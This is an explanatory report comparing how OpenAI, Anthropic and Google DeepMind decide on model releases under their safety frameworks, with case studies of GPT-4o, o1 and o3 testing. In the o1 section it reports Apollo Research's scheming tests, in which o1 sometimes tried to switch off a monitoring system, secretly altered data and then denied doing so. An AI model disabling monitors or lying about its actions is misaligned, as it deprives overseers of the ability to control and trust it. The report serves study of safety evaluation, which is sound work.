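# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind weigh internal and external risk judgments before releasing AI models

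## Who decides on a release at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack, and whether the model's protections would prevent this. Outside organisations sometimes run their own tests or review the company's reasoning.

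OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a public policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. The three companies' rules on testing are fairly similar, but they differ more on who makes the final decision and how much of a role people outside the company have.

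### From test results to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a safety framework, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A capability determination is the developer's formal conclusion on whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest public description of how a company makes this determination, so a biology test at OpenAI is a useful example.

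A model reaches OpenAI's lower biological threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. OpenAI's staff start with automated tests that cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. The staff decide beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold.

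A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out everything the model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI therefore tests a variant that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users keep finding new techniques after a release. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) records the company's October 2024 admission that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample many answers and keep the best. It also records the company's view that the risk of seriously underrating its models was low. Developers also save versions of a model, called checkpoints, many times during training,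 and a tester who receives an early checkpoint may examine a somewhat different model from the one the public later gets.

OpenAI's staff put the scores and their caveats into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of senior OpenAI staff. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI describes the decision about the threshold as a holistic judgment based on all the evidence, including how much the tests can be trusted.

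If SAG concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, staff must write a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways the harm could happen, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. After reviewing both reports, SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The company's leadership then decides. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning in a system card, which accompanies a new model. Google publishes a shorter document for its own models, called a model card.

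Tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, although the companies' policies rely on them to do so. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it had rewritten its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. The threshold for automated AI research is also hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

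The people who determine a model's capabilities are often uncertain, and they also have a product to launch. It therefore matters a good deal who they are and who can overrule them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Version 2, released on 15 April 2025, a day before o3 and o4-mini, keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the two lower grades because they had played no part in how it ran the process. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in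 damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automated attacks, from start to finish, on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies carried out from nothing more than a high-level goal |
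| AI self-improvement | An effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, for which one sign is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Version 2 also changed how OpenAI judges safeguards. Previously, the company re-ran its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score, but that score is little evidence of what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals. Under version 2, staff choose a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard.

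"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. SAG only advises. Leadership appoints SAG's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the policy.

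The board of directors sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the process does not require the board to approve a release beforehand. If the chief executive overrode SAG, only the directors could overrule that decision, and only if they chose to step in. The staff who had objected would owe their seats on SAG to the leadership they had opposed.

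OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system first. The argument is about marginal risk, the risk that one company's release adds to what already exists. If another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and poor safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area, provided it judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, publicly announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

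These conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Because its minimum is set by comparison with the competitor, it could be only slightly stricter than a careless company's practice. SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds in its ordinary assessment of safeguards, which does not require the special public acknowledgement.

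In addition to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, which explains how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of the Preparedness Framework. For biology and cybersecurity, it sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI also confirms in the document that it has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, when it could not rule this out.

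The regulatory document adds little about who decides on a release. In it, OpenAI gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes and otherwise refers readers to the Preparedness Framework appendix that describes the roles of SAG, leadership and the board.

OpenAI was revising that framework in the second half of 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security. OpenAI cited a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September,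 OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 of the framework.

The designation concerned the least developed part of version 2, which set no safeguard standard for Critical models. OpenAI had written that it would halt further development until it had specified one, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It set out safeguards for Critical capabilities in the same announcement as the designation.

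The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models (cited in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides on a release together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Successive versions of the policy have changed what the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do about a release. The Trust is a group of trustees from outside the company's management who have the power to appoint directors.

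Until February 2026, Anthropic used if-then commitments, which required it to have a given set of safeguards in place if a model reached a given threshold. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, added protection against attempts to misuse a model for weapons and against theft by people without state backing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which describes the system in its final form, took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

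Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of improvements in technique had accumulated. Its staff then had to argue that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on the basis of a Capability Report and, where the model needed one, a Safeguards Report. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision to go ahead before acting on it, but they did not need the consent of either.

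On paper, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible too, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was security.

Anthropic gave up this design in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. One reason it gave was that the tests were ambiguous. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing as an example the research organisation RAND's judgment that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It also argued that if a careful company paused by itself, less careful ones could take the lead.

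Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. A rule that penalizes a finding so heavily makes it harder for the people responsible to judge risk honestly, especially when the evidence could support either answer.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices with chemical or biological weapons. It now lists stronger measures, such as security against state-level thieves, as recommendations to the industry. Periodic risk reports replace the old system of tying specific safeguards to capability thresholds. In these reports, Anthropic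 gives its reasoning on how large the risks from its models are and whether the benefits justify them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic does not have to publish a report with each release, but it must provide a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. At least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how it affects development and release.

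They then "promptly" share the decision with the board and the Trust. Under version 2.2, the two bodies were told before the company moved forward, so the change slightly reduces oversight. But both must now approve the risk report if Anthropic regards the risk from AI across the industry as high and its case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI's comparable clause requires it to tell the public.

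Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases. Both involve what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or which are plausibly behind a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control. It will also delay to match its competitors if all of those with such models can make strong safety arguments.

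Williams and Freund first reacted badly when the rewritten policy dropped the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became less critical on closer study, because they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. That seems the right criticism to focus on. Under if-then rules, outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic applied the promised safeguards after finding that a model had reached a threshold. A risk report discloses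 much more of the company's reasoning, but a reader who finds that reasoning poor can't point to a rule that Anthropic has broken.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google assesses a new frontier model against the CCLs before its first external release. It reassesses later versions only if the model has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Its testers also use alert thresholds, set slightly below the CCLs, to catch a model that might cross a CCL before the next full assessment.

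When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's staff write a safety case, which is an argument that can be assessed and that says why safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For misuse, the argument can draw on how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely the model will be released, how often people have tried to cause such harm, and what other public models can already do. Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but less than severe harm. A model that reaches only this level needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

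Google can release a model only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The same function can accept the risk of a small release to trusted testers without a full assessment. Google does not say which committee, office or person performs this function. The new governance section in version 3.1 of its policy is a single paragraph that describes the company's internal structure as well established and comprehensive, with clear responsibilities at all levels and legal, compliance and safety reviews that staff can escalate. Readers therefore cannot assess whether Google's decision-makers are independent enough, a question they can at least ask about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose policies show who would be accountable for a bad decision.

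Of the three companies, Google has the loosest rules on taking competitors' models into account. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google treats this as one ordinary consideration among several, and does not have to announce that it has used it or get extra approval. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and says it weighs safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

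### Where outsiders come in

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's argument for its safety. METR, an American non-profit that relies on donations, introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy and measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or covertly pursues aims they did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and is publicly funded. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce.

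An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees or goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic addresses this with rules for the formal reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on work with Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have no comparable rule in their frameworks.

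An outside organisation's judgment can enter a release decision in three ways. It can be evidence, which the company weighs with its own test results and may discount. It can be advice that the company must either follow or give reasons for rejecting. Or it can be binding, so that the company cannot release the model until the organisation is satisfied.

The three frameworks almost always treat outside judgment as optional evidence. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Similar qualifications apply to outside tests of its safeguards. SAG "may opt" for an independent expert opinion, which it considers alongside other evidence. In its wording for regulators, OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate"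 and considers external evaluations as it sees fit. Anthropic includes outside tests in its risk reports "as appropriate" and says it will usually ask trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft. In each case, the company chooses whether to ask, whom to ask and how much weight to give the answer. None of the three promises evaluators a minimum period of access before a release.

Anthropic's external review of risk reports comes closest to advice that the company must answer. The review is compulsory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Requiring both conditions makes some sense, since anyone can criticise a report that hides nothing important. But the bar for "highly capable" is very high, and a model could be dangerous in other ways long before it could replace Anthropic's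 research staff. When Anthropic introduced the rule in February 2026, it said that none of its models at the time needed such a review and that it was running pilots. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review of any risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

Reviewers see far more of the report than the public does. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, though it can give different parts to different reviewers. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how good the reasoning is, where they disagree and whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. They must not disclose confidential information, but are otherwise free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

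Anthropic has not committed to replying to the outside reviewers' criticism, so any pressure on it comes from publicity. The review also comes late. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, which is normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the outside review before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later make that a requirement. A separate yearly review by a third party checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

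No outside evaluator can block a release under any of the three frameworks. At OpenAI only the leadership and the board can stop one, and at Google only an unnamed governance function can. An outside reviewer who thought an Anthropic model was too dangerous could say so publicly, but Anthropic could keep selling it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a borderline case because its trustees do not run the company but could block a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk by refusing to approve it. The trustees are still part of Anthropic's governance, and ordinary risk reports do not need their approval.

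Anthropic thinks outside judgment should be a condition of release, but not for itself alone. In its recommendations to the industry, it writes that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review these arguments under voluntary schemes. Wanting the condition to apply to all developers is consistent with Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since a company that accepted an outside veto while its competitors did not would be at a disadvantage whenever its release was delayed. Without such a veto, and apart from any legal requirements, an evaluator's influence on a release depends on how the company chooses to respond.

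## GPT-4o and o1: OpenAI's risk scorecards of 2024

In 2024 OpenAI still used the first version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it summarized the risks of each major model in a scorecard. GPT-4o, which works with speech and images as well as text, came out in May and was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, followed in December. OpenAI graded both Medium overall, the highest grade at which it could release a model. Later models are far more capable, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest, but the arguments about how OpenAI obtained them recurred with later releases.

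### How the scorecard worked

The scorecard had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Model autonomy meant a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself, or acquire resources such as computing power. For each category, OpenAI's staff chose indicators that linked test results to the grades Low, Medium, High and Critical. When a result reached or came close to an indicator's threshold, SAG examined the data further before settling on a grade. The model's overall grade was the highest of its four category grades.

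OpenAI graded each model twice. The pre-mitigation grade described what the model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI's staff assigned it using research versions that had not gone through the usual safety training. The post-mitigation grade described the model with its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation grade was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was High or below. A model that was High without safeguards could therefore reach the public if the safeguards brought it down to Medium.

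| Category | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN weapons | Low (biological threats) | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| Overall | Medium | Medium |

These are the grades before safeguards. Since neither model scored above Medium, OpenAI could have released both without showing that its safeguards worked. To be cautious, SAG kept o1's overall grades the same after safeguards. OpenAI did lower the grade for one part of the CBRN assessment, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nine specialists had held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that did not refuse, and rated ten of them Medium. The version with safeguards refused all the worrying prompts, so OpenAI graded that version Low in this area. OpenAI gave up this kind of inference in version 2 of the framework.

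### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model Medium risk solely because of persuasion. OpenAI compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, measuring how far each shifted people's political opinions. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. This barely met the threshold for Medium that OpenAI had registered beforehand. OpenAI rated the voice version Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by humans, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking with a person.

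The other grades were not borderline. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's hacking ability with 172 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of the full self-replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps.

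OpenAI's handling of these tests became a public dispute in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported on it. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and staff then fitted the tests into a single week despite complaints from employees.

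OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He thought this was enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

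So the two sides agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was enough. To cope with the tight schedule, the preparedness team held rehearsals in the weeks before and had human evaluators ready in several cities. In April it also agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it let the testers fail the new version without delaying the launch. But the team also had to warn SAG that it would have little time to study the results, which was a poor use of the group because its job is to question them.

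GPT-4o did so badly on the tests that a week was probably enough to establish that it could not replicate itself or carry out serious attacks. Even the employees who complained had expected it to pass. The only close call was whether to rate persuasion Low or Medium, and OpenAI could release the model with either rating. The schedule is more worrying, because leaders chose the release date first and staff then fitted the tests into the remaining time. With a model closer to High, the same schedule could have led to a serious mistake.

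Outsiders had little chance to correct OpenAI's risk ratings for GPT-4o. More than 100 external red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, worked on it between early March and late June, mostly on risks from its voice features. But METR and Apollo Research, the two organisations that assessed its more general dangers, began only after OpenAI had launched the text version. METR tested the model on 77 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Apollo tested how well it could reason about itself and about others' beliefs, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers or users. A critic wrote in a forum post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, that these assessments were better than nothing, but that testing before deployment would have been much better. The critic had earlier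 complained that OpenAI had not published the scorecard, which appeared on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

### The evidence behind o1's grades

o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on weapons. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met the Medium threshold. It thought the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal.

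Forty-six biology experts compared answers from o1 without safeguards with some of the best answers human experts had written with internet access. They judged o1's answer more accurate 75% of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 80% of the time. Six other biologists used o1 for a week, and all found that it helped them beyond what they could get from the internet, although it sometimes made up details. Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security in the life sciences, tried to design new chemical and biological weapons with o1. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low, and found that o1 gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new threats that would work.

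OpenAI graded o1 below High because it thought the model could not help non-experts create a biological threat, since they would still need hands-on laboratory skills that o1 could not replace. That view was reasonable in 2024, and some test results supported it. For example, o1 did worse than the median PhD scientist at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. But it beat the median expert on multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, and none of OpenAI's tests put novices in a laboratory with the model. OpenAI's conclusion therefore rested more on an argument about the skills novices lack than on measurements of what they could do with o1's help.

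o1's Medium grade for persuasion came mainly from a test using posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters found o1's replies more persuasive than people's about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI counted only results above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. In response to the two Medium grades, it increased its monitoring for misuse in both areas and trained o1 to refuse some requests for political persuasion.

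### The joint US and UK test

Some outside experts tested o1's dangerous capabilities before its release, which had not happened with GPT-4o. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as the two government bodies were then called, examined its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development. They shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the launch. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes three limits on their testing.

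The evaluators had access to the model only for a limited period. They ran their tests on a small set of tasks, fixed the problems they found, ran the full set, fixed more problems and ran it again. They wrote that real users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance, and that a longer evaluation with more resources could have given clearer results.

Their version of o1 also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. This may have helped them measure raw ability, since a model that refuses fewer requests reveals more of what it can do. But it meant their results could not show how well the finished product would resist misuse.

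The most serious problem was that o1 kept making mistakes when using tools and formatting its output. Most of the tests ran it as an agent, with scaffolding that passed its commands to a virtual computer and returned the results. A command in the wrong format can make the model fail a task it could otherwise complete. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for o1 to recover from errors, but still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests.

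| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 Cybench hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

For the hacking tests, the table gives the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Cybench is a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. o1 solved 18 of them, or 45%, and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error on o1's score is about eight percentage points by the institutes' formula, so the gap is not large. It is still more than noise, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's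 o1 Model*. NIST is the American standards agency that housed the US institute.

On the UK's easier hacking tasks, o1 did worse than the best comparison model. At the next level up, for a "cybersecurity apprentice", the technical report gives 46% for both models, but NIST gives 36% for o1. The institutes found that o1 was about as capable as the comparison models overall, except in cryptography, where it was more capable. Those models were all already public, so this suggested that o1 would add little new danger in the areas tested. The finding was also consistent with OpenAI's Low rating for cybersecurity.

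The institutes wrote in a disclaimer that nobody should take their results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". Their tests were too limited for that, since they measured only some of o1's abilities in three areas, for a short time and without all of its safeguards. To judge a release, the institutes would also have needed to know how well the finished safeguards worked, who would try to misuse the model and how much harm those people could do. OpenAI had to make that judgment, with the institutes' results as one piece of evidence.

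It is hard to tell what OpenAI did with that evidence. It mentioned the government tests in one sentence of the o1 card and left out the results, which NIST published on 18 December, almost two weeks after the launch. OpenAI did not link any change in o1 to the tests.

### What METR and Apollo could not rule out

METR had similar trouble with tools in September 2024, when it tested o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released that month, and the smaller o1-mini. Neither did better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

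OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one it released. With METR's basic software, the checkpoint seemed to do worse than a public model on long tasks. After METR adapted the software, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task, and better than the best public model did with the basic software. METR still estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were likely spurious, for example because o1 misused its tools. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training.

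These results weaken the case for OpenAI's Low rating for autonomy, but they do not show that it was wrong. OpenAI's own tests gave only a lower bound on the risk. To show that a model is safe to release, a company needs an upper bound, which METR could not provide with the time and information it had.

Apollo tested o1 for scheming, this time before the release. It told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In 5% of such cases o1 tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring system, and in 19% it secretly altered data to suit its own goal. When questioned afterwards, it usually denied what it had done. Apollo thought this was unlikely to lead to catastrophe, because o1 was not good enough at acting on its own, but its tests did not measure that risk directly. It recommended that developers monitor models' reasoning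 for scheming when using the models for high-stakes work. OpenAI published the findings prominently, but its scorecard had no category for scheming, so it did not grade them separately.

### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

Readers of the o1 card soon noticed that o1 often did worse than o1-preview. On college-level hacking challenges, for example, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview solved 25%. An OpenAI engineer who posts under the name Roon said on social media that the company had not run some of the tests on the released version, which he said was better. He did not know why OpenAI had not made this clearer.

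Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under his first name, made the fullest complaint. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he argued that OpenAI had released a model with a safety document about a weaker one, and had not made this plain. In the card, published on 5 December 2024, OpenAI had warned only that the numbers for the model in use "may vary slightly". Mowshowitz also wanted to know whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a stronger variant. He asked OpenAI for comment on 11 December and had no substantive answer two days later.

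The forum post *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* also quotes Roon's defence, which was that progress had become so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards. He added that the company ran its preparedness tests to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities. That purpose makes the problem worse, because a test on a less capable version is the wrong kind of evidence that a model is not dangerous.

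OpenAI gave a proper explanation on 19 December, when it added a section on the scope of testing to the card. It had tested refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) on the version it released on 5 December. It had run the preparedness tests, on which the scorecard depended, on an earlier "near-final" checkpoint, which the external red teamers also used. Both versions had the same base model, but the released one had some further training that made it better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI had decided that the results from the earlier checkpoint still applied.

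Zvi was therefore wrong to assume that the refusal and jailbreak tests used another version, but right about the tests for dangerous capabilities, which matter most for the release decision. OpenAI's reason for carrying over the results is plausible but not quite reassuring. It had blamed o1's weak hacking scores largely on o1 following instructions less well than o1-preview, and it then improved instruction following, among other things. The government testers and METR had also struggled with formats and tools. The released o1 may well have been better at the tasks on which the tested versions did poorly.

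This probably did not change o1's grade for cybersecurity. o1-preview had scored higher on the same challenges and was also graded Low, so the final o1 would have had to improve considerably to reach even Medium. OpenAI could have released it at Medium anyway. But OpenAI could have settled the question by repeating a few of the tests on the final version and publishing the results. It released another update to o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover.

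OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, was clearer. It named the checkpoints from the start, and OpenAI ran most of the tests on the model it launched. OpenAI also rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy risk, one grade higher than o1. Three months later, it replaced the four grades with two thresholds, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first under the new rules. By then, there were new complaints that outside testers had too little time.

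## o3 and o4-mini: short outside tests in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Like o1, they reason at length before answering, but they can also browse the web, run code and edit images while they do so. OpenAI judged that neither model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards its framework requires. None of the outside testers whose findings it published disagreed, but there was a dispute over whether anyone had had enough time to assess the risks.

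### Days instead of months

On 11 April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). These OpenAI staff and outside testers said they now had only days to evaluate a new model. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

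Short tests can miss dangers that take a while to find. Testers of GPT-4 noticed some of the model's concerning abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

The critics also objected to what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to fine-tuning models for some tests, for example by training them further on specialised biology data, to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model, a complaint that readers of the o1 card had made four months earlier.

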